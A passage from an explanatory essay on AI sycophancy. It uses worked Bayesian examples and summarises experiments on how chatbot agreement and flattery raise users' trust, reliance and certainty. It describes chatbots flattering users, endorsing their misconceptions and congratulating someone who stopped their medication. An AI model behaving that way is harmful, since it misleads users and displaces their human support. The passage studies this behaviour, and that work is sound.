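| Useless source, diet is not the cause | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 | 0.003125 |

The products add up to 0.251822. Dividing by this total gives Tom's new probabilities:

trust that the source is good = (0.236196 + 0.000001) / 0.251822 ≈ 0.94

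belief that diet is the cause = (0.236196 + 0.012500) / 0.251822 ≈ 0.99

Tom's arithmetic is correct. But if the chatbot agrees with whatever he suggests, it would have agreed five times whether or not his diet was to blame, so its answers are no evidence about the cause and his belief should still be 0.80. A friend who was 80 per cent sure that Tom's diet was *not* the cause could ask the same chatbot, become 99 per cent sure of that, and trust it as much as Tom does.

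Tom's belief can also be written as an average. Five agreeing answers would make him almost certain if the source were good and leave him at 0.80 if it were useless. He now puts the chance that it is good at 0.94, so his belief is about 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.99. Noor and Yang show that, in general, people who doubt a source act as if they average what they would conclude from each version of it, weighted by how likely each version now seems. Even if Tom's trust had stayed at 0.50, his belief would have risen to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90. His growing trust accounts only for the further rise to 0.99. Someone who already half trusts a source can therefore become surer without trusting it more, much as belief rose without a rise in moral trust when Cheng and colleagues used warm replies.

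Tom's mistake was to leave out a possibility. Let him allow for a third kind of source, one that always agrees, and give each kind a starting probability of one third. The thirds cancel, so only the chances of five agreements matter:

good source: 0.8 × 0.59049 + 0.2 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.4724

useless source: 0.03125

source that always agrees: 1

These add up to about 1.5036. The probability that the source always agrees is 1 / 1.5036, or about 0.67, and the probability that it is good is 0.4724 / 1.5036, or about 0.31, slightly less than the one third he started with. His belief about his diet becomes 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.80, or about 0.86. His belief peaks at about 0.87 after three agreements, falls to 0.82 after twenty, and keeps falling towards 0.80, because a longer unbroken run is more likely to come from a source that always agrees.

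Few people would start out so suspicious. The next table shows the result of five agreements for different starting probabilities that the source always agrees. The remaining probability is split equally between the source being good and being useless.

| Starting suspicion that it always agrees | Suspicion after five agreements | Trust that it is good | Belief in the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
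| 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.86 |

A user who has heard that chatbots flatter people, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this one is doing so, ends up almost as convinced as a user who has never heard that they do.

Suspicion can also backfire if it covers only sources that always agree. Suppose Tom gives each kind of source a starting probability of one third, and the chatbot agrees four times and disagrees once. The disagreement lets him rule out a source that always agrees, so his trust that the chatbot is good rises to 0.63 and his belief to 0.93. Both are higher than after five agreements out of five. A chatbot that flatters him most of the time and occasionally objects would look more reliable to him than one that never objects, unless he has also considered a source that only leans his way.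 This fits Sun's remark that subtle shifts of opinion are hard to detect.

### When agreement is good evidence

Tom's original reasoning would have been sound if he had consulted five competent doctors, none of whom had heard his theory or spoken to the others. Agreement is evidence when the source is good at the subject and reaches its answer without knowing what the user believes.

Chatbots can fail the second requirement in two ways. The answer may depend on the view the user just stated, which is the problem in Tom's case. Five answers from one model may also amount to a single judgment repeated five times, even if the model doesn't tend to flatter. If so, Tom has received only one agreement, which would take his trust to 0.60 and his belief to 0.90.

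A user can check whether a chatbot is echoing their opinion by asking the question without giving an opinion, or by giving the opposite one. Naveed and Fain ran this kind of test with quarrels told from both sides. Someone who tells only one side doesn't learn whether the chatbot would also have found the other party not at fault.

How much weight people should give an adviser's agreement also depends on how often they are right themselves. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants' first answers were right 71 per cent of the time in a task with dots and 59 per cent of the time in one about the dates of events. When a question has two possible answers, a perfect adviser agrees with people exactly as often as they are right. An adviser who agreed with participants 95 per cent of the time in the dates task would have to be wrong on at least 36 per cent of the questions.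 The further an adviser's rate of agreement rises above people's own accuracy, the more questions the adviser must get wrong. People who overestimate their own accuracy will therefore also overestimate how often a perfect adviser would agree with them.

People who can't check whether their advisers are right seem to judge them by agreement. One experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) independently varied how often advisers were right and how often they agreed with the participant. When participants got no feedback, the trust they reported depended on agreement, not accuracy. But both agreement and accuracy affected how far the advice moved their confidence. Even participants who learned after every trial whether the adviser had been right gave advisers some credit for agreeing.

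The study also compared people with computer models of how trust might form. A model that only counted agreements strongly favored agreeing advisers and could barely tell accurate ones from inaccurate ones. Another model, which gave more weight to agreement when the person was confident, could distinguish accuracy from agreement. This adjustment makes sense because a competent adviser tends to agree with people's well-founded judgments more often than with their guesses. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with both, so users have reason to be suspicious when it endorses a guess.

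Judging a source against one's own reasoning is riskier if that reasoning is biased. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, modelled people who follow the news on a long series of issues and never learn the truth about any of them. Each person judges a source by how closely its reports correlate with their own reasoning, which they assume to be noisy but unbiased.

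The less people know about a subject, the more a slight shared bias inflates their trust in a source. Suppose a person's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth. It would then have a correlation of 0.2 with a perfectly accurate source, and normally 0 with a worthless one. But if the person shares a political slant with a worthless source, and this raises the correlation between them to 0.1, the person sees half the agreement that a perfect source would produce. They conclude that the source has an accuracy of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

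Gentzkow and colleagues show that people can come to trust unreliable sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones, and become overconfident in their own reasoning. Gentzkow and Shapiro's earlier model was essentially static and couldn't explain how such differences in trust last. Reading a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily help, because people judge all of them with the same biased reasoning. In the newer model, the sources are separate outlets with their own biases, so a person has to come across one that shares their slant. A sycophantic chatbot is a like-minded source for everyone, including people whose views are too unusual for any newspaper to cater to.

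### Validation and feeling understood

People may also trust a source because they want its message to be true. This is hard to separate from honest inference, since people usually believe what they would like to believe. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) separates the two by tailoring messages to each person's beliefs. Participants gave a guess that they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them which it was, and they judged whether that source always told the truth or always lied. To the participant, both messages were equally likely from either source, so a purely Bayesian reader would learn nothing about which source it was. Participants still trusted messages more when they favoured their own political side, on topics such as immigration, crime and gun laws. Liking a message can therefore raise trust even when agreement with prior belief can't explain it,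 although political loyalty may work differently from the wish to have been right in a quarrel.

Research on flattery supports this. Du and colleagues draw on self-affirmation theory, which holds that people want to protect their sense of self-worth, so they readily accept praise that supports a favourable view of themselves and like the person who gives it. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer also improved people's mood and their evaluations of the computer, even when they recognised that the feedback was insincere or inaccurate. They also note that flattery between people often has an audience that may ridicule it, but usually nobody else is watching when a chatbot flatters its user.

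*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* provides more direct evidence, with the neutral comparison that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues lacked. To make the neutral AI, the researchers had a model write an ordinary reply, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. In one of the five studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either this version or a sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths), 0.54 higher on emotional support, and 0.39 higher on giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next.

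The difference in informational support, which covered practical advice and new perspectives, was only 0.07 and not significant. So people rated the sycophantic AI higher for comfort but rated the two AIs about equally informative, even though the researchers had designed the neutral one to present several perspectives and the sycophantic one to support the user's own. If the sycophantic AI did offer fewer other perspectives, its users either didn't notice or didn't think this made it less informative.

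People don't seem to want validation above all from a machine. In another of the studies, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI. They valued emotional and esteem support much more from people, and informational support about equally from both. Naveed and Fain mention an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI.

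Yet when 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. Many users evidently chose the AI that made them feel understood without first deciding that it was the better adviser.

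This weakens the idea that pleasure makes people overrate a chatbot's *competence*. Feeling understood is closer to what questionnaires on moral trust are meant to measure, and it gives people a reason to come back whatever they think of the advice.

### Noticing agreement without discounting it

Users often notice sycophancy. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven short exchanges based on real incidents. Each exchange had a neutral reply and a manipulative one that used, for example, flattery, hidden advertising or a false claim to be a licensed counsellor. Participants weren't told which was which. They recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (83 per cent), but only half of them spotted it in the scenario about excessive flattery.

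People who recognised a technique still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases, or 18 per cent. The share was 3 per cent for the hidden advertising and 32 per cent, or 8 of 25 people, for the flattery. Since 17 people spotted the flattery, the 25 may include others who recognised it once the interviewer had explained it. The numbers for any one scenario are tiny, but the difference is easy to understand because flattery gives the user something, whereas an advertisement serves someone else's purposes. One participant described the flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

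Many participants who missed the manipulation saw a chatbot's agreement and praise as ordinary good manners. Others considered only whether it had answered the question, and some trusted it more than they trusted themselves. In the flattery scenario, the chatbot gave an inflated estimate of the user's IQ, and one participant who knew little about AI said they would have assumed the estimate was right. Another called a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact". Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies had a stronger effect on people who saw their source as objective.

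The 83 per cent is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because participants could compare two replies to the same message, while people using a chatbot at home normally see only one. In one exchange, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. The sycophantic reply congratulates them, and the neutral one urges them to speak to a healthcare provider. One participant found the congratulations "heart-warming", but after reading the other reply they wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?", and felt deceived.

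Online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy are similarly divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5 per cent of the discussions and positive feelings in about 10 per cent. Some users defended the behaviour as a legitimate technique from psychotherapy. Only 1.3 per cent reported a loss of trust, such as "I can't trust its evaluation". People who post about sycophancy are hardly typical users, and someone can lose trust without writing about it. Still, if noticing agreement automatically destroyed trust, such complaints should have been more common.

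Inference and pleasure each explain part of why agreement can pass for competence. A user who judges a chatbot by how well it fits their beliefs may notice its flattery and still underestimate the chance that the substance of an answer was flattery too. A user can know that a chatbot sometimes flatters people without knowing which answers to discount. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, found that even a simulated user who allows for sycophancy remains vulnerable. They also point to two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose false beliefs kept growing even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

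Users who mainly enjoy the validation may have nothing to discount. One participant interviewed by Shi and colleagues preferred an inflated IQ estimate to a cautious answer because it gave a definite number, but admitted that they "didn't entirely believe" it.

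## How trust turns into reliance

Lena can enjoy the chatbot's approval, even believe it, and still ring the friend who knows both her and her brother. Her higher opinion of the chatbot continues the conversation loop through reliance only if it changes what she does. Experiments that record behaviour suggest that trust and reliance are less closely linked than the simple chain implies. In one, a sycophantic chatbot led people to act on far more bad advice, although they rated it no more reliable than its rival. In a three-week trial, people moved towards a sycophantic AI as an adviser, and this change was associated with feeling understood by it rather than with feeling more certain.

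### Four forms of reliance

The four habits that count as reliance can occur separately. For example, someone can use a chatbot every day and still check everything it produces. Each habit therefore needs its own measure.

| Form of reliance | Common measure | Weakness of the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following advice | How often the final choice matches the chatbot's, or changes after hearing from it | The person might have made the same choice anyway |
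| Skipping verification | Logged visits to other sources | Opening a page doesn't mean reading or weighing it |
| Returning to the system | Minutes, messages or sessions when use is voluntary | In a study, payment can bring people back |
| Asking it instead of people | Stated preference for AI or close others, and time spent with others | People can ask both |

Trust questionnaires record people's opinions of a system. In the one used in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people rate statements such as "I can trust the system" and "The system has integrity" from 1 to 7. The study also logs actions such as copying, pasting and scrolling to find patterns that distinguish high from low overreliance.

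When answers are plainly right or wrong, researchers can calculate overreliance and its opposite, underreliance:

overreliance = wrong answers followed / wrong answers received

underreliance = right answers rejected / right answers received

Two people can give the same answers on a trust questionnaire and still rely on a chatbot differently. Suppose Lena and Tom both rate their trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7 and ask it the same 20 factual questions, of which it gets 15 right and 5 wrong. Tom follows all 20 answers. Lena looks up anything that surprises her, and follows 14 of the right answers and 1 of the wrong ones. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers a person follows, so Tom's is 100 per cent (5/5) and Lena's is 20 per cent (1/5). Lena also rejects 1 of the 15 right answers, an underreliance of about 7 per cent.

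Even this measure needs a comparison with how people would have answered alone. If Tom would have given the same wrong answers to two of the five questions without help, the chatbot misled him on at most three. If the chatbot was sycophantic, all five wrong answers might repeat his own mistakes. It would then have changed none of his answers, and the harm would be that he missed a correction that a better source would have given him.

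There are no correct answers against which to check emotional support, so *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional overreliance by the way people lean on an AI, for example when their use becomes compulsive, pushes out other relationships or replaces their own judgment. The study examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the listed behaviours appeared in 63 per cent of the conversations, but in only about 10 per cent of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5 per cent of conversations. People who donate their chats may be unusual, and transcripts don't show harm that users never mention to the chatbot. Still, far more conversations contained one of these behaviours than observable harm, which is a reason not to treat every sign of emotional reliance as damage.

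### Why equal trust can lead to different behaviour

A user decides whether to check an answer partly by how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the user gives to the answer being right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. If a check always exposes an error, it is worth making when

(1 − p) × L > c

so the user should stop checking once p rises above 1 − c/L.

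Say a check takes £2 worth of time. If a mistake would cost £5, checking stops being worthwhile above p = 0.60. If it would cost £50, the threshold is 0.96. A user with p = 0.80 should therefore check only the answers where a mistake would cost £50. If flattery raises p to 0.90, the user should still check them, but if it raises p to 0.97, the user stops. Trust can therefore rise a good deal before behaviour changes, and then a small further rise can have a large effect. Lena's case is worse than either of these, because checking means an awkward call to her friend and she may never find out that the chatbot was wrong.

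In everyday use, people seem to weigh what an AI tool lets them do against the consequences of an error. The ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that its participants did this more than they decided whether to trust the tool. The study argues that this complicates an older view of automation, in which trust builds through repeated good performance and falls after failures. Such weighing would explain why the graduate students interviewed by Pal and colleagues, who had nobody else available at 2 a.m., used an AI they distrusted.

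Trust still predicts some behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured trust and reliance separately, after conversations with an AI that varied in its tone and its use of the person's context. Reliance meant siding with the AI against experts, and 38 to 44 per cent of participants, depending on the version of the AI, switched from approving the experts' choice to rejecting it. Among the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.040). Knowing more about AI predicted reliance nearly as strongly. The study found no evidence that warmth or personal context influenced reliance through trust. Because it varied the AI's style and not trust itself, the link between trust and reliance is a correlation.

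### Acting on bad advice without extra trust

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot can increase overreliance without increasing people's trust in it. In the experiment, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning each tried to repair two programs, one that predicted who earns a high income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

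Both chatbots used the model GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model that had seen the solutions gave the chatbot a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic, so it tended to endorse those misconceptions. The other had no such instruction and tended to correct them.

With the correcting chatbot, students closed on average 49 per cent of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

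To see why, two researchers divided each session into stretches of work with a single goal and classified how the student had used the chatbot in each. Students relied on the two chatbots in a similar share of these stretches (p = 0.83), and a similar share of their questions contained a misconception (p = 0.52). Yet overreliance took up 47 per cent of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 per cent with the correcting one. Students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, though they rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and felt more engaged when using it. When asked to compare the two, 12 of the 24 students had noticed no difference, and another 5 mentioned only things like tone or formatting.

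The difference between 47 and 3 per cent came largely from the advice, since the students' willingness to rely on it barely changed. Bo and colleagues counted a stretch of work as overreliance when the chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student acted on it. A chatbot that seldom confirms mistakes gives people few chances to do this. For example, a student who acts on 80 per cent of all advice, whether good or bad, would act on bad advice in 4 per cent of exchanges if 5 per cent of the advice were bad, and in 48 per cent if 60 per cent were bad.

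One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several more exchanges trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Another told the correcting chatbot that a model was not overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely to work well on new ones). The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored it and later rated its reliability low, still believing that overfitting might not be the problem. The student judged the chatbot less reliable because it contradicted a mistaken belief, which is the inference Gentzkow and Shapiro described for newspapers.

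The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. The researchers encouraged students to include their own theories in their questions, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots had behaved alike when people simply asked what was wrong. The hidden list of misconceptions also made the second chatbot more corrective than an ordinary one, and there was no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap reflects the value of being corrected. The sample was also small, with 24 students from one university. But the result does show that sycophancy can do harm without first raising trust, if people already rely on the chatbot and bring it mistaken ideas.

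### Who checks the answers

Checking should protect people from a wrong answer, but many never check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. Each person saw three wrong answers. For example, one question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, and the wrong version of the chatbot's answer named Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

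Checking was mostly all or nothing. Eighty-two people opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 never opened one, together 73 per cent of the sample. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. The threshold rule would predict such a split because every question carried the same 10p reward. People whose trust was above the threshold would have had no reason to check any answer, and those below it would have had reason to check them all. Settled habits could also produce this pattern.

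People who trusted chatbots more sent the experiment's chatbot more questions of their own but looked elsewhere less. In the statistical model, among people with the same underlying inclination to check, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust cut the odds of opening an ordinary website to about a fifteenth of what they were. Averaged over everyone, it cut the odds to a little under half of what they were, based on a standard approximation.

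Higher trust also roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong, and made people more likely to answer correctly when it was right. The two effects cancelled out over the six questions, so people who trusted the chatbot more did not score noticeably better or worse. They would probably have scored better with a chatbot that was usually right, which is why Lee and See judged trust by whether it matches what a system can do.

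Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that participants brought to the task, but measured it afterward. Someone who checked all six answers could have found that three were wrong, and would then have had good reason to report low trust, while someone who checked none would have seen no mistakes. Low trust may have led people to check, or checking may have lowered their trust, and a single measurement at the end can't separate the two. *Adjust for Trust* avoided this problem by recording trust before the next decision.

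The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's warmth. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and a friendly offer to continue. This tested tone rather than sycophancy, because both versions gave the same answer whatever the user thought. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with wrong answers (p = 0.030). Its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that a warm tone sways people when a chatbot is wrong, but the data are equally consistent with a general tendency to agree with a friendly chatbot. Across all the answers, that tendency was not quite significant either.

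People who visited ordinary websites more often were no more accurate than the rest. Those who tended to consult other AI tools more did score higher, but the same person did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual. Their higher scores may therefore have come from something else about them, such as knowing how to judge an AI's answer. The number of page visits shows whether people tried to verify an answer, but is a poor measure of how well they did it.

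### Three weeks of personal advice

Returning to a chatbot and asking it instead of other people are habits, which take longer to study. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, followed people for three weeks as part of five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Two of the five studies, described earlier, found that a sycophantic AI provides the comfort and validation that people mostly want from those close to them.

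Another of the studies examined the point at which someone like Lena decides whether to make the phone call. In it, 592 people described a personal situation, named someone they would normally ask about it, and then discussed it with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those with the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand them (d = 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the other person was a friend or relative than when they were a romantic partner. The study measured expectations, so we don't know from it how many people then skipped the conversation.

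The analysis of the three-week trial included 1,364 people. Those assigned to an AI discussed possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. Of these participants, 84 per cent completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, a small effect (d = 0.19). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic AI would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

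The shift appeared early and then persisted. A strong loop should have widened the difference each week. A steady difference better fits a constant effect of sycophancy, or a weak loop whose later rounds add very little.

Participants with the sycophantic AI felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral AI, and their ratings rose faster over time. The AI can't have achieved this by getting to know them over several conversations, because the researchers reset the chat history after each one. Participants' certainty, however, stayed flat or declined slightly, and did not differ significantly between the two groups.

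Ibrahim and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of sycophancy's effect on the preference for AI advice passed through intermediate changes, such as feeling understood. They multiplied the sycophantic AI's effect on each intermediate measure by that measure's association with the preference. Feeling understood accounted for 0.22 points of the total 0.37, or 59 per cent. Finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48 per cent, and feeling good after them for 34 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the three experiences overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the preference for AI advice.

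These results suggest another route from affirmation to reliance, in which Lena returns to the chatbot because its affirmation makes her feel understood. In the simple chain, she relies on it because affirmation makes her trust its judgment. Performance trust may still play a part, since perceived helpfulness is close to it. But if trust were the main link, one might expect people who trusted AI advice before the trial to respond more strongly to sycophancy, and they did not.

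The researchers assigned the type of AI at random, so the experiment supports the claim that sycophancy increased both the feeling of being understood and the preference for AI advice. It is less certain that feeling understood contributed to that preference, because the researchers could not assign the feeling. People who came to prefer the AI for some other reason may have started to say that it understood them, and mediation analysis would count part of that association as an effect of feeling understood.

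Participants with the sycophantic AI also reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. With the neutral AI, people felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap accounted for 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. How understood they felt by other people did not change significantly. Apparently, the sycophantic AI made participants feel almost as understood as their friends and family did, and those relationships seemed less special by comparison.

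An additional study with 1,099 people didn't support the explanation that sycophantic conversations leave people thinking worse of whoever they discussed. After one conversation about a conflict, those who talked with a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked with a neutral AI did, and were no less able to consider that person's perspective.

The trial found a change in whom participants with the sycophantic AI said they would ask, but no detectable drop in the time they spent with others (d = −0.03). A person could see friends as often as before and confide in them less. Some users report replacing people outright. One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment said, "I don't talk to TAs and profs anymore," and described asking ChatGPT the same questions instead.

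The trial also could not show whether sycophancy brings people back of their own accord, because it paid them to hold a fixed number of conversations. Cheng and colleagues found that people said they were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, but only in comparison with a disapproving one. The choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people return by choice. In that study, 54.6 per cent of people chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33 per cent expected from an even split among the three AIs. Neither the order of the conversations nor the topic made a significant difference. However, people made a single choice minutes after first meeting the AIs, so the result is evidence of attraction rather than habit.

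### Does use cause dependence, or dependence cause use?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants, who largely decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured participants' loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

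None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. But in every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including greater emotional dependence. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it also tended to depend on it more.

The random assignment doesn't show that heavy use makes people dependent, because it determined only the kind of chatbot and conversation, while participants decided how long to spend. Dependence could just as well lead to heavier use, since someone who feels unable to cope without the chatbot will open it more often. Loneliness, stress or a recent break-up could also cause both.

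Suppose half the users are lonely. The lonely users spend 30 minutes a day with the chatbot and score 3 on a dependence scale, while the others spend 10 minutes and score 1. Users who spend 20 more minutes a day therefore score 2 points higher. But if loneliness causes both differences, cutting the lonely users' time by 20 minutes would not lower their dependence scores.

Trust raises the same difficulty, because habit can produce it. One participant in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." More frequent users in that study tended to report more trust (a correlation of 0.33). If use and trust each increase the other, there may be no single answer to which came first, but researchers could still measure how strongly each affects the other.

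To find out whether use increases dependence or dependence increases use, researchers need to change one of them at random. They could send daily reminders to a random half of the participants. If the reminders add 10 minutes of use a day and dependence rises by 0.1 points, each extra minute adds about 0.01 points, provided that the reminders affect dependence only by increasing use. To test the other direction, researchers could give a random half of users more support from other people and see whether those users become less dependent and then open the chatbot less. Fang and colleagues' trial did neither, and it didn't vary sycophancy, so we can't tell from it whether agreement brought the heavy users back.

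Surveying the same people more than once helps show which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, time with others held steady. But that trial lasted three weeks, and people who seek out a companion app may differ from adults whom researchers recruit and assign to an AI.

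Only 37 per cent of the original users answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted these 108 as having zero use at follow-up, and found consistent results when they excluded them. They also applied a statistical correction for the people who didn't reply, which works only if its assumptions about those people are right.

Even if everyone had answered both surveys, researchers would not know the order of events in the year between them. Someone may have lost touch with friends in the spring and turned to the app in the summer, or the other way round. With a third survey, researchers could test whether a change in app use between the first and second surveys is followed by a change in human contact between the second and third, and whether the reverse pattern is just as strong.

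## How agreeable answers make people more certain

The conversation loop continues only if Lena leaves the chatbot surer that her brother was unfair than when she started. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether this happens. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people much surer they were right, but only compared with a chatbot that told them they were wrong. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in confidence between their personas, and in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, certainty stayed the same or fell slightly.

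Part of the disagreement probably comes from the information that chatbots supply along with their approval. A chatbot can make users more certain by offering only facts that fit their view, even if every fact is true. It can also weaken a belief they have held for years by offering good evidence against it.

### Evidence picked to fit

Tom, who blames his diet for his tiredness, might ask the chatbot for examples instead of asking whether it agrees. Suppose it describes five people who felt better after giving up bread. All five may be real, and Tom may count each one as evidence that he is right. But the chatbot picked them because he had mentioned his diet, and if he had blamed his mattress, it would have described people who bought new ones.

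Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model this kind of circular evidence. A user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each of several hypotheses a probability. The user tells the chatbot one of them, h*, and gets back a new piece of data, d₁. The user then revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

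The new probability of h is proportional to the old one multiplied by the chance of seeing d₁ if h were true. This rule is correct when d₁ doesn't depend on what the user said. With enough such data, a user whose hypotheses include the truth will settle on it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from the cases one would expect if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and applies the same rule.

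Suppose a hidden rule produces sequences of three numbers, and users consider only two possibilities, "even numbers" (the truth) and "even numbers rising by two". They give each a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers happens to rise by two. A user who proposes "rising by two" receives 8-10-12. That sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the user's belief in the narrow rule becomes

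0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

If the user keeps proposing the same wrong rule, the next two sequences raise this belief to 0.99 and then 0.999, even though the chatbot has sent nothing false.

If half of 1,000 such users propose each rule, the 500 who propose the wrong one, "rising by two", all raise their belief in it to 0.91. The other 500 propose "even numbers", so the chatbot draws from all sequences of even numbers. Of these users, 50 happen to get a sequence that rises by two and also move to 0.91, while 450 get one that doesn't and correctly move to 0. The average belief in the wrong rule is 550 × 0.91 / 1,000, or 0.50, the same as at the start. If the chatbot had ignored everyone's guesses and drawn from the true rule, 900 users would have dropped the wrong rule and the average would have fallen to 0.09.

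Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. To find the average new belief in h, they take the updated belief for each possible d₁ and weight it by how often users receive that d₁:

Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × [ Σ over h* of p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀) ]

The sum over h′ comes from Bayes' rule and covers every hypothesis that might be true. The sum over h* covers every hypothesis a user might state. The two sums are identical, so they cancel and leave

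Σ over d₁ of p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

which is the average belief before the conversation. The same argument applies to every later round. The population makes no progress on average, while individual users who keep proposing one hypothesis become more and more convinced of it.

The proof assumes that users state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so one they give a probability of 0.3 comes up 30 per cent of the time. People might instead always state the one they think most likely. If all 1,000 users initially gave the wrong rule a probability of 0.6 and proposed it, one reply would raise that probability to 0.94. The population would then move away from the truth, which is worse than making no progress.

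These users become more certain even if they don't want their hypothesis to be true. The chatbot never shows them contrary evidence, so they have none to ignore. Their one mistake is to assume that the examples don't depend on what they said. Motivated reasoning may add to the effect in real conversations, but the effect occurs in the model without it.

### A guessing game with five chatbots

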